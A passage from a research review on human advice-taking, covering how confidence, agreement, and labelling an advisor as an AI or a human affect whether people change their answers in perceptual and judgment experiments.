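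Participants' own confidence rose with their partner's stated confidence when the two agreed, but not when they disagreed. Similarly, in the house-price experiment, the size of a partner's bet mattered only if the partner agreed. The estimated effect after disagreement was about a tenth as large as the effect after agreement, and its margin of error excluded the larger effect. The difference is therefore not explained by there being half as many disagreements to analyse.

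The study's design may explain why the partner's confidence had no measured effect after participants rejected the advice. Participants saw the advice before they chose, so they could follow a confident partner whenever their own impression was weak. Those who rejected confident advice probably did so because they had seen the motion clearly. Their strong evidence would raise their confidence, while the partner's disagreement would lower it. These two influences could cancel out, so the missing effect does not prove that participants ignored the partner's confidence.

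Mousavi Harris and colleagues describe their result for rejected advice as being about switching, but the regression they cite predicts confidence. In their analysis of switching, the partner's stated confidence had no significant effect after adjusting for the other factors. A graph suggests that participants switched more often after agreeing with more confident advice, as we would expect if the advice worked by making them surer.

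Participants' odds of switching after an error were about 1.4 times as high with more accurate partners as with less accurate ones, but their reported confidence in the motion was no higher. They may have learned which partners were reliable and used that knowledge only when they had an error to explain.

Participants switched at different rates after confirmation and rejection when their partner was accurate, but at the same rate when their partner was less accurate. Accuracy alone would not justify so large a difference between partners, because the less accurate ones had only 30 percent more visual noise than the participant and their agreement was still informative. Switching rates after confirmation and rejection were also almost the same with less confident partners, although half of those were highly accurate. Participants may have undervalued accurate partners who sounded unsure,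 much as Zonca and colleagues' participants overvalued advisors who were always confident. These comparisons come from separate graphs for each kind of partner, based on fairly few errors, and the paper does not report a test of whether the differences between partners are reliable.

### Does the advice work through confidence?

Mousavi Harris and colleagues conclude that advice changes strategy by changing confidence. When a partner agrees, participants become more confident about the direction, and that confidence leads them to blame the environment for an error. Under the blame rule, advice can affect strategy only through confidence, so once *c* fully reflects the advice, the partner's agreement has no further effect.

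The main result fits this account less neatly than the conclusion suggests. The coefficient of 1.38 comes from an analysis that included participants' reported confidence, so it measures the part of the effect that reported confidence does not explain.

The paper's other estimates suggest that reported confidence accounts for only about a sixth of the total effect of confirmation on switching. Confirmation raised reported confidence by 0.12 in the units of the analysis, and each full unit of confidence raised the log-odds of a switch by 2.34. Multiplying the two gives an effect through confidence of about 0.29, compared with 1.38 for everything else. The two estimates come from different sets of trials, so the fraction is only a rough guide.

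The remaining five sixths could still involve confidence. If the ratings are a coarse or noisy measure of how sure people feel, including them in the analysis removes only part of that feeling's effect. Alternatively, participants may have used the partner's answer directly after the error, reasoning that two people were unlikely to have misread the same dots. The partner's accuracy affected switching but not confidence, which supports this explanation. Agreement might also have served as an excuse, since people find it easier to believe they were not at fault when somebody else made the same choice. The paper does not establish whether confidence is the only link between advice and strategy.

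#### Experiments that could separate the routes

One test would be to show participants the partner's answer only after they learn that they made an error, so that it could not affect their confidence when they chose. Any remaining effect on switching would have to come from how they explained the error. Comparing this with the effect of advice shown before the feedback would indicate how much the earlier rise in confidence adds.

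Researchers could also raise confidence without using an advisor. In the experiment described earlier, Rollwage and colleagues altered a display of moving dots so that participants felt slightly surer without becoming more accurate. If the same change made people switch strategies more often after errors, confidence alone would be enough to produce the effect. Pairing people with a confident partner might also raise their confidence. Esmaily and colleagues found, in groups of 12 and 15 people, that participants paired with a more confident partner answered faster and more confidently but no more accurately. Their pupils were also smaller between trials, which is consistent with lower uncertainty and suggests that they were not merely imitating the partner's ratings. Under the blame rule, people who become surer without becoming more accurate should give up a working strategy too quickly.

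Either experiment would be better if participants answered before seeing any advice, as they do in judge-advisor studies. The program could then confirm answers at random, so that confirmation no longer depended on how well the participant had seen the dots. Participants would also need to report their confidence on a finer scale, before and after the advice.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a partner described as an AI. The possible explanations for the effect of agreement lead to different predictions about the result. If agreement matters because it makes a misreading of the dots less likely, an AI and a person known to be equally accurate should cause the same number of strategy switches. If it matters because people like to share the blame with another person, agreement from an AI may have a weaker effect.

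## Whether it matters that the advisor is called an AI

Several experiments have tested whether people switch answers more often when their advisor is called an AI than when it is called a human. If people know how accurate the advisor is and respond only to that accuracy, the label should make no difference. But people judging images usually change more of their rejected answers when they believe the advisor is an AI. In medicine and finance, people often prefer a human advisor.

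### How confident a machine seems

In five of Colombatto and Fleming's seven experiments, participants watched a person and an artificial agent make a series of choices and rated how confident each seemed, from 0 to 100. The two agents were equally accurate and fast.

| Experiment | What the agents judged | Participants | Confidence attributed to the AI | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
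| 1 | Which image hid a striped pattern | 113 | 54 | 46 |
| 2 | The same, with fast, machine-like answers | 109 | 64 | 52 |
| 3 | The same, with a "computer algorithm" instead of a robot | 56 | 57 | 48 |
| 4 | Which country had more or fewer people | 59 | 63 | 59 |
| 6 | Which emotion a face showed | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Participants rated the machine as more confident than the person in every experiment except the one on emotions. They also rated the agents as more confident when they answered quickly, and when they answered correctly on easy trials. In the three experiments with striped patterns, difficulty affected ratings of the machine less than ratings of the person. Participants may have expected a machine to have less difficulty with faint images, which would be a reason to follow its advice on hard trials in particular.

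In the first experiment, the gap was largest at the start of a block and shrank as participants watched, especially if they had seen the person first. We would expect this if people start with a high opinion of machines and lower it when they see one make mistakes. But the gap did not disappear. In all four experiments where the machine seemed more confident, participants also rated it afterwards as more competent and trustworthy than the person.

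### Following the advice

Experiment 5 tested whether people also follow a machine more than a person. Its 52 participants looked for the striped pattern and then received advice from "another participant" or a "computer algorithm". The advisors rejected 36 percent of first answers, and participants changed their answers after 29.5 percent of those rejections. The odds of a change were about four times as high with the algorithm as with the person (a log-odds coefficient of 1.37).

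If that ratio applied to all rejections pooled, and each advisor made half of them, participants would have switched after about 43 percent of the algorithm's rejections and 16 percent of the person's. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the coefficient describes the difference for a given participant, and pooling people who vary in how readily they switch brings the two rates closer together. The effect is in the same direction as in Sanchez and colleagues' experiment, where the rates were 54 and 35 percent.

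Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people follow machines more because machines seem more confident. Experiment 5 cannot confirm this, because participants did not rate the advisor's confidence. They may instead have thought that the algorithm was more likely to be right.

#### Separating the label from the advice

Advice from a real AI differs from human advice in more than its label. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) separated the effect of the label from that of the advice itself by varying both who gave the advice and who participants thought had given it. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They then saw the advisor's answer and could change their own. The advice came from a neural network or from earlier participants, and the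 researchers described each source truthfully to one group of 50 people and falsely to another.

| Switches after a rejection | Described as an AI | Described as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Advice from people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

On average, the label changed the switch rate by 18 percentage points, while the actual source changed it by only 3. When participants thought the answers came from an AI, they followed other people's answers almost as readily as the network's. Each participant had only one advisor, so the effect does not depend on people comparing a human with a machine, as it might in Colombatto and Fleming's experiment.

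The network's accuracy did little to justify this extra trust. The researchers had trained it on earlier participants' answers, which were right 63 percent of the time, and the network was right on 66 percent of new displays.

Glickman and Sharot also ran a version without an advisor, a baseline that most of these experiments lack. Participants changed 4 percent of their answers when they only had a chance to reconsider, and 0.2 to 0.4 percent after a confirmation, whatever the advisor was called. Confirmation therefore prevents a small number of changes that people would otherwise make.

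The label also affected what people learned. The network had picked up a slight bias in its training data and exaggerated it, so it called 65 percent of displays "more sad" when only half were. Participants who knew they were working with an AI gradually adopted this bias in their own first answers, which they gave before seeing any advice on that display. By the last block they answered "more sad" 61 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for participants who thought the network was a person.

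#### A word puzzle

The effect also appears in word puzzles. Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, gave 154 people puzzles in which one word links three others, as "ball" links "base", "room" and "bowling". The researchers told one group that the advice came from an algorithm trained on similar puzzles, and the other that it was the consensus of people who had done the task. In both groups, half the advice was good and half was bad. Participants changed 31 percent of their answers in the algorithm group and 18 percent in the crowd group. These are shares of all answers, not just rejected ones, so we cannot compare them directly with the switch rates above.

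The algorithm group also finished with fewer right answers, 67 percent compared with 80 percent in the crowd group. The advice probably did not cause this gap, although Bogert and colleagues warn that people may become complacent when they work with machines. Judging by the paper's counts of changed answers, the algorithm group was right on only about 59 percent of puzzles before seeing advice, and the crowd group on 73 percent. Advice then raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points in the algorithm group and 7 in the crowd group.

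This difference also explains part of the gap in switching, since people who get more puzzles wrong have more reason to change their answers. After the researchers adjusted for initial accuracy, confidence and several other factors, the odds of a change were still 1.9 times as high with the algorithm. The label therefore seems to have an effect here too, but a smaller one than the raw gap.

Participants were also more confident in their final answers when the advice came from the algorithm rather than the crowd, even allowing for their initial confidence. They were about as confident after bad advice from the algorithm as after good advice from the crowd.

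### When people prefer the human

Algorithm appreciation is a preference for machine advice. The term comes from *Algorithm appreciation*, in which Logg, Minson and Moore report six experiments where people relied more on advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. One task was to make a numerical estimate about an image. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice more readily than equally good advice from a person. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* notes that aversion is strongest after people have seen the machine make a mistake. One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they treat any error as a sign that the whole system is faulty, but excuse a person's error as the result of circumstances.

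The same initial belief could produce both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. Suppose someone thinks an algorithm is equally likely to be infallible or to be right 70 percent of the time. They should expect it to be right 85 percent of the time, and prefer it to a person who is right 75 percent of the time. A single error shows that the algorithm isn't infallible, so their estimate falls to 70 percent and they should prefer the person. Updating beliefs about accuracy can therefore explain a sharp loss of trust after one mistake, but not why someone would keep rejecting an algorithm that has proved more accurate than a human advisor.

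Reviews differ partly because they cover different decisions. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and found a slight aversion on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Responses depended on the field and on what researchers called the AI. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer an AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for a personal approach.

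Dot tasks clearly meet the second condition, since nobody needs personal treatment to learn which box has more dots, but health care often doesn't meet it. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes a study in which people strongly preferred human experts to AI for advice on health and money, especially health. This preference could still be a judgment about accuracy, because a patient may accept that a system is right about most people but doubt that it is right about them.

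People's stated preferences also don't fully predict how they use advice. *Believing or doubting*, an article from CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors made diagnoses with advice that always came from humans but was sometimes labelled as AI. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it had the AI label. But the quality of the doctors' diagnoses depended on the quality of the advice, whatever its label.

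#### Slower decisions about an AI's advice

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, looked for aversion in how long people take to decide. Their participants, who were not doctors, saw X-rays with advice such as "AI: Fractured" and pressed a key to agree or disagree. There were two experiments with 46 people each. The human advice supposedly came from other participants in the first experiment and from trained radiologists in the second.

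People took longer to respond to the AI, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In a model of these times similar to the drift-diffusion model described earlier, evidence built up equally fast for both advisors, but the threshold for a decision was higher for the AI. Participants seem to have wanted more evidence before deciding either way, out of caution rather than a lower opinion of the AI's advice.

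The second experiment supports this conclusion less strongly. The model's estimated probability that the threshold was higher for the AI was 70 to 83 percent in three of the four conditions, but only 31 percent in the fourth.

Caution had little effect on people's decisions. In the first experiment, they agreed with the AI as often as with other participants. In the second, they agreed slightly less often with the AI than with the radiologists, but only when the advisor correctly said that there was no fracture (88 versus 92 percent). The advice appeared together with the X-ray, so participants had not chosen an answer before seeing it. The results therefore do not directly contradict the experiments in which people changed their answers more often after advice from an AI.

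### A mistaken belief about accuracy

The simplest explanation for the label effect is that people think machines are better at some tasks. Someone who believes this and weighs advice by how accurate they expect it to be will follow a machine more than a person on those tasks, which is a mistake only if the belief is wrong.

A modest mistake about the advisors' accuracy would be enough to produce this difference in switching. Under the noisy switching rule described earlier, with σ = 1, a person who is 85 percent confident in their answer will switch on about 13 percent of rejections from a human advisor they think is right 65 percent of the time. They will switch on about 32 percent of rejections from an AI they think is right 78 percent of the time. These figures are close to Glickman and Sharot's averages of 14 and 32 percent. With more noise, the difference in believed accuracy would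 have to be larger.

#### Evidence for this explanation

If beliefs about accuracy drive the effect, it should reverse on tasks that people think humans do better. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested this with four tasks. Participants marked their answer on a sliding scale, then saw advice and could move the slider. The advice was the same under both labels and came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random changes.

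| Task | Who participants expected to do better | Moved the slider, AI label | Moved the slider, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| City in a photograph | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Income from census data | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Sarcasm in online posts | Humans | 34.0% | 39.8% |

The effect of the label changed direction exactly where the general belief about which advisor was better did. Individuals also moved the slider more often if they thought the kind of advisor they had was better at the task. The label affected whether people used the advice at all, but among those who changed their answer, it made no detectable difference to the size of the change. This fits the earlier evidence that people tend either to ignore advice or to respond to it clearly.

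*People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a similar reversal. People conformed more to an AI when they counted objects, and more to a human when they said what images meant to them. People's opinion of a particular system matters as well. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports an experiment with 410 people in which those who thought a language model was more intelligent took its advice more often, but those who thought it was more conscious did not.

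Colombatto and Fleming tested whether such beliefs have a causal effect. In Experiment 7, 57 participants watched two algorithms look for the striped pattern and saw whether each answer was right. One algorithm was right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. The researchers then made both equally accurate, at 65 percent, and stopped showing whether answers were right. Participants still rated the previously better algorithm as more confident (59 versus 55), competent and trustworthy.

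#### Results that fit less well

Experiment 7 shows that beliefs about accuracy can affect how confident a machine seems, but they may not explain the whole effect of the AI label. A 25-point difference in accuracy produced a gap of only 4 points in perceived confidence, while the AI label produced gaps of about 9 to 12 points in the first three experiments. If the confidence gap were proportional to the accuracy gap, people would have to believe that machines are more than 50 points more accurate than humans to explain the label's effect, which is impossible when the humans are right about two thirds of the time.

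This comparison is rough. Participants saw only 44 answers from each algorithm before the accuracies changed, and a lifetime of impressions about computers may have a stronger effect than those answers. But people may also think machines do not hesitate, however accurate they are. Experiment 7 did not involve advice, so it does not show how much changing people's beliefs about accuracy would affect switching.

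The experiments on emotions are also hard to reconcile. In Colombatto and Fleming's Experiment 6, participants did not judge the AI to be more confident than the person, and Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people may not expect machines to be good at reading faces. Yet Glickman and Sharot's participants switched their answers more than twice as often when they thought the advisor was an AI. Their task was to average 12 faces at a glance, which may feel more like measurement than naming the emotion on a single face. The experiments also measured different things, since participants in Experiment 6 judged the agents' confidence and received no advice.

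In Experiment 6, participants attributed more confidence to whichever advisor they saw second. Those who saw the AI first rated the person's confidence higher, by 73 to 69, while those who saw the person first rated the AI's higher, by 71 to 67. Colombatto and Fleming think surprising mistakes by the person improved participants' opinion of the AI. But ratings also tended to rise during each block, so a general upward drift could have favoured the second advisor.

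A mistaken belief should also weaken as people gain experience. The gap in perceived confidence shrank over time, but in Glickman and Sharot's experiment the label's effect on switching did not change significantly over 300 trials. However, their participants had little chance to correct the belief, because they saw whether the advisor agreed with them but were not shown the right answers.

### When people know that the accuracies are equal

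If the label affects people only because they misjudge the advisor's accuracy, telling them the accuracy should remove the effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues told every participant in all four of their tasks that the advisor was right 80 percent of the time, whether they called it an AI or a human. How often people moved the slider still differed by about 6 percentage points between the two labels.

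Participants may not have believed the 80 percent figure, or may have thought that it did not apply equally to every question. For example, they may have suspected that the AI would miss a particular piece of sarcasm. The effect is much smaller than the 18 points in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, where nobody received such information. But the tasks differed, and so did the measures, since moving a slider slightly is not the same as switching answers, so this comparison does not show how much the information helped.

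In a further test with the paintings, Vodrahalli and colleagues told some people that the same advice was 65 percent accurate and others that it was 95 percent accurate. Earlier, when the stated accuracy was 80 percent, participants who thought their kind of advisor was better at the task had used the advice more. This relationship disappeared at 65 percent and reversed at 95 percent. Stated accuracy may therefore change how people use their general beliefs about AI, but the pattern is too irregular to show how.

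*Putting a human in the loop* reports that participants chose to receive a recommendation from an algorithm rather than a human 66 percent of the time, even when they knew the two were equally accurate. Choosing the algorithm was not a mistake, since neither advisor was better, but it shows that people had some other reason to prefer it or did not fully accept that the two were equal. The preference grew by another 7 percentage points when participants could adjust the recommendation afterwards.

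Professional knowledge may reduce the effect of the label. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions shown in photographs. The advice came from a real AI model. The doctors moved the slider on 29.7 percent of cases under the AI label and 29.8 percent under the human label. With so few doctors split between the two labels, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 6 percentage points.

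Researchers would need to use one task, vary the advisor's label, and tell only half the participants that the advisors are equally accurate in order to measure the effect of that information. None of these experiments did so. Colombatto and Fleming propose that stating a system's overall accuracy could prevent people from overestimating its confidence, but they did not test this.

*The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice* (Kitadai and Nakamoto, 2026), a trial registered in January 2026, may provide more evidence. Participants look at an image for about ten seconds, choose how many apples or other objects it contained, and may revise their answer after advice from one or several humans or AI systems. The researchers chose four images that AI systems tend to get wrong, so the trial could show whether people follow an AI even on tasks it does poorly.

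The researchers planned to finish by the end of February 2026, but no results appear to be public. The laboratory part, with 240 people, may also be too small to detect an effect of the label. They calculated that it can reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more between groups, and the label had a smaller effect than that in Glickman and Sharot's experiment.

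## How agreement comes to stand in for accuracy

A label such as "AI" gives people only a first guess about an advisor's accuracy, which they can improve as they work with the advisor. If they learn the right answers, they can count the advisor's mistakes. Without feedback, they can still see how often the advisor agrees with them, and many seem to treat frequent agreement as a sign of accuracy. Whether this is sensible depends on why the advisor agrees.

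### What an agreement rate can reveal

Let *c* now stand for a person's average accuracy over many trials, instead of their confidence on one trial, while *a* is still the advisor's accuracy. With two options and independent errors, the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agreement}) = ca + (1-c)(1-a) = (1-c) + (2c-1)\,a$$

If the person does better than chance, 2*c* − 1 is positive, so more accurate advisors agree with them more often. The table shows the agreement rates for someone who is right on 71 percent of trials, which is typical in the dot task.

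| Advisor | Accuracy | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 54% |
| Independent | 80% | 63% |
| Independent and perfect | 100% | 71% |
| Copies the person's answer | 71% | 100% |

Agreement is evidence of accuracy among independent advisors, but an advisor who copies the person's answers agrees most often and adds no information. People could in principle detect copying, because even a perfect independent advisor rejects every wrong answer and so, in the long run, cannot agree with someone more often than that person is right. But overconfident people may not notice when an advisor agrees too often. If they believe they are right 90 percent of the time, an advisor who agrees on 80 percent of trials will look like an independent one with an accuracy of about 88 percent.

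Agreement is also a weak signal of accuracy, because a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. After 60 trials with each advisor, about one person in six would, by chance, have agreed more often with the less accurate one. Someone who is only guessing learns nothing about accuracy from agreement, because every independent advisor agrees with them half the time.

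People can learn how accurate an advisor is faster if they consider how sure they were of each answer. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. Suppose a person wonders whether an advisor is right 80 or 60 percent of the time. If the advisor rejects an answer the person was 90 percent sure of, the odds that the advisor is right 80 percent of the time should fall by 38 percent. If the person was only 60 percent sure, they should fall by 8 percent. For someone who is certain of an answer, the advisor's response is as informative as feedback.

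### Trust with and without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung used three versions of the dot task to test whether people learn about advisors in this way. In each version, one group heard a tone after every wrong final answer and another group received no feedback on individual trials. The researchers measured trust by asking participants to rate the advisors and by recording how much each advisor's advice shifted participants' confidence.

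The advisors in the first experiment made independent errors. Two were right 80 percent of the time and two 60 percent. In each pair, one advisor was always right when it said it was sure, while the other's stated confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. The 46 participants gave higher ratings to the more accurate advisors and to those with meaningful confidence, and these advisors also influenced them more. Feedback made no reliable difference to either result. Within the group that got no feedback, the effects on influence were statistically significant, but the effects on ratings narrowly missed significance.

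In the second experiment, also with 46 people, the researchers varied the advisors' accuracy and agreement separately. Each advisor was right on either 80 or 60 percent of trials and agreed with the participant on either 80 or 60 percent. An advisor with low accuracy and high agreement often made the same mistakes as the participant. The table gives each property's effect on trust as generalised eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in trust that the property explains.

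| Measure of trust | Effect of accuracy | Effect of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, with feedback | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Ratings, without feedback | Not significant | 0.18 |
| Influence, with feedback | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Influence, without feedback | 0.02 (borderline) | 0.06 |

Without feedback, participants rated advisors by how often the advisors agreed with them and showed no reliable sign of noticing which were more accurate. They used the advice slightly better than they rated it, since accurate advisors influenced them somewhat more. Advisors who usually agreed with participants also influenced them more on the trials where the two disagreed, so participants had formed an opinion of each advisor and were not just dismissing unwelcome answers one at a time.

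Agreement still mattered when participants had feedback, although they could learn anything it indicated about accuracy from the tones. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people value agreement for its own sake. Alternatively, participants may have been unable to keep an exact record of four advisors over hundreds of trials and used agreement to fill the gaps.

The third experiment tested whether confidence affects trust. Its three advisors had the same accuracy (70 percent) and the same overall agreement rate (58 percent). One agreed more often when the participant was right and confident, another agreed more often when the participant was right but unsure, and the third agreed at a rate that did not depend on confidence. Without feedback, the 23 participants trusted the first advisor significantly more than the third. But they did not trust the first reliably more than the second, which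 the theory predicts they would trust least. The experiment therefore supports a role for confidence but leaves uncertain exactly how it affects trust.

The order was different in the group that received feedback. Its 25 participants gave their highest ratings to the advisor who agreed with them when they were unsure, and their lowest to the one who agreed when they were already confident. This preference is reasonable because support is more useful to people when they are in doubt.

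Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated networks of agents who learn whom to trust. When judgments were independent, agents who relied on confidence-weighted agreement came to trust the more accurate agents. However, agents who were poor at the task had trouble telling good advisors from bad. When some agents shared biases and none received feedback, agents formed clusters in which they trusted others with the same bias.

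### Choosing whom to ask

People can often choose their advisors, and someone who asks only those who agree with them will rarely be corrected. Jaquiery and Yeung studied this choice in nine experiments with 360 people. Each participant worked with two advisors in turn and then chose which to hear from on each trial. In three experiments, participants did the dot task without feedback. In the other six, they answered questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, with feedback in three experiments and without it in three.

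The experiments compared three pairs of advisors. The table shows how often participants chose the advisor named first, so 50 percent means no preference.

| Pair of advisors | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45%, not significant | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52%, not significant |
| Agreeing or accurate | 46%, not significant | 51%, not significant | 17% |

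In the dot task, participants somewhat preferred the more accurate advisor without ever learning who was right. They showed no such preference in the task with dates, but there agreement gave them little evidence about which advisor was better. They were right on only 59 percent of the questions, so the two advisors agreed with them at almost the same rate, 55 and 52 percent. At those rates, and with just 15 trials per advisor, even someone who counted every agreement would have favoured the better advisor only about 58 percent of the time.

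Participants also chose the more agreeing advisor when accuracy was nearly equal and they had no feedback. In the dot task, the two advisors agreed with participants on 77 and 52 percent of trials, an agreement gap three times as large as the one between the accurate and inaccurate advisors. Yet the preference for the more agreeing advisor was only slightly stronger than the preference for the accurate one, at 61 percent compared with 57. If people only counted agreements, we would expect a bigger difference. There was also no reliable link between how often an advisor had agreed with a participant and how strongly that participant preferred it, although the design left little variation to detect one.

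The evidence that feedback removes the preference for agreement is weak. The preference seemed to disappear when participants had feedback, but the difference between 63 percent without feedback and 52 percent with it was not significant.

#### Agreement against accuracy

The hardest test for the theory was a direct choice between an agreeing advisor and an accurate one. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter on the same research, predicted that people without feedback would choose the agreeing advisor. In the dot task, this advisor agreed on 80 percent of trials and the accurate one on 63 percent, but participants as a group had no consistent preference. Some always chose the agreeing advisor, some always chose the accurate one, and the rest chose each some of the time.

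One explanation is that some people care more about agreement and others more about accuracy, so their choices cancel out when averaged. Jaquiery and Yeung also suggest that participants may have become suspicious of an advisor who agreed with them even when they were nearly guessing. An accurate advisor agrees more often when people are confident, because confident answers are more likely to be right, but the agreeing advisor agreed just as often when participants were unsure.

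Participants could not have identified the agreeing advisor just by weighting each agreement by their own confidence, because it agreed with them at least as often as the accurate advisor did at every level of confidence. They would have had to notice that its agreement did not depend on how sure they were, and the experiment does not show whether anyone did.

The agreeing advisor's accuracy was misleading. It was right on 63 percent of trials, but only because it usually repeated participants' answers, which were usually right. It confirmed 80 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones, so its advice gave participants no information about whether their answers were right. While participants were getting to know the advisors, the accurate one raised their accuracy by 5 percentage points and the agreeing one lowered it by 1. In the version with dates, where participants marked their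 answers on a timeline, the accurate advisor reduced their average error by 9.7 years and the agreeing one by 1.5.

Feedback made people much better at choosing between the two advisors. Participants who had learned the right dates chose the agreeing advisor only 17 percent of the time. This was the strongest preference for one advisor over the other in any of the nine experiments.

### Advice that matches what everyone expects

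An advisor can also agree with what is generally likely rather than with a particular person's answer. Some economists have argued that experts will tell customers what they already expect, because this makes the experts seem competent and increases demand for their advice. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested 307 people in Toulouse to see whether customers respond this way.

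Participants guessed the colour of a ball that a computer drew from a jar of ten. They knew that six or seven of the balls were green and the rest were blue. In the simplest version, they had one robot advisor, which was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). Participants received free advice for their first guess, then decided whether to buy the same robot's advice about a second draw. Advice usually cost 5 points, and a right guess earned 500.

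With seven green balls, a perfect robot would say "green" 70 percent of the time and a defective one 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, hearing "green" should raise the chance that the robot was perfect from 50 to 58 percent, and hearing "blue" should lower it to 38 percent, which was too low for its next piece of advice to be worth buying.

Participants bought the second piece of advice equally often whichever colour the robot had named. When the researchers asked some of them how likely the robot was to be perfect, their answers differed by only 4.8 percentage points depending on whether it had said "green" or "blue", instead of the expected 21. With six green balls in the jar, their answers did not reliably differ. About half of those asked did not change their opinion of the robot, and those with a higher opinion of it were no more likely to buy its advice. Most participants still followed the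 advice they received.

This result seems to conflict with the preference for agreeing advisors in the dot task. The strength of the evidence cannot explain the difference, because one "green" answer was stronger evidence about the robot than one agreement is about an advisor. A "green" answer multiplied the odds that the robot was perfect by 1.4, while an agreement in the dot task multiplies the odds that an advisor is right 80 percent of the time, instead of 60, by only about 1.15.

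The experiments differed in two other ways that may matter more. Participants in Toulouse saw one piece of advice before deciding whether to buy, whereas those in the dot task had 60 trials with each advisor. The Toulouse participants also hadn't made a guess when the first advice appeared, so the robot's advice matched the contents of the jar rather than their own judgment. People may need repeated agreement, or agreement with something they have already said, before it affects their trust. An experiment could test the second possibility by asking for a guess before the first advice.

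### Judging an AI by how often it agrees

People who use an AI model often do not know how accurate it is and may not learn the outcome for months. A college that uses a model to assess applicants will never see how the rejected ones would have done. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people then judge the model by whether it agrees with the answers they are confident in.

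In the first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their partner again. The workers gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Most people in an earlier study had felt confident about the first 20 cases. The model agreed with the usual human answer on 40, 70 or 100 percent of these cases, depending on the worker's group, but it was right on 70 percent of them for every group.

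All groups then saw identical advice on ten harder cases. Participants whose model had agreed with them most on the earlier cases switched to its answers more often than those whose model had agreed least. The difference was about half a standard deviation, and it appeared whether the advice was right or wrong. The high-agreement participants also rated their model as more accurate, competent and trustworthy, though they had received no feedback.

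The model that agreed on every case gave participants the least help. The usual human answer was wrong on six of the first 20 cases, and this model repeated all six errors. The model that agreed on 40 percent of cases got those six right but was wrong on six others. It could have corrected people's errors if they had been able to tell which of its disagreements were correct.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases. How much people relied on the model in the harder cases then depended on this figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment, agreement kept some influence even with feedback, but participants had to work out each advisor's accuracy from hundreds of results. Agreement may matter less when people are given a single clear number.

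A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement reduced reliance if the model had otherwise agreed mostly with answers people were confident in, but made no difference if it had agreed mostly with answers they were unsure of. Confidence therefore affected how people judged the model, but they did not simply subtract disagreements from agreements.

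### Agreement among several AIs

When several advisors give the same answer, people can also treat that agreement as evidence. If three independent advisors are each right 70 percent of the time, their unanimous answers are right about 93 percent of the time, but if all three are copies of one system, that figure is only 70 percent. If the three give a single shared answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, their unanimous answers are right about 76 percent of the time, much closer to the figure for copies.

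In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. The 260 participants in the main study predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or the outcome of a speed date. Every AI was right on exactly 70 percent of cases, and a language model wrote a short explanation for each prediction. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice.

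People gave better final answers with three AIs than with one on the income task (74 versus 71 percent) and the dating task (68 versus 64 percent), but not on the task about reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The table shows how people responded to panels of three.

| Task | Switched to the majority: unanimous | Switched: split 2–1 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous | Kept: split 2–1 |
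|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A unanimous panel made people much more willing to switch answers, including when their first answer was right. Participants became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident after split advice. In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67 to 38 percent on the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 percent on the dating task.

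Some participants said they felt pressure to follow the majority, while others said they used it as a kind of vote. In a further study with 88 people, giving the three AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change how often people switched answers. This is some evidence that people mainly treated agreement as information, although those who felt more pressure followed the panel more in some versions of the task.

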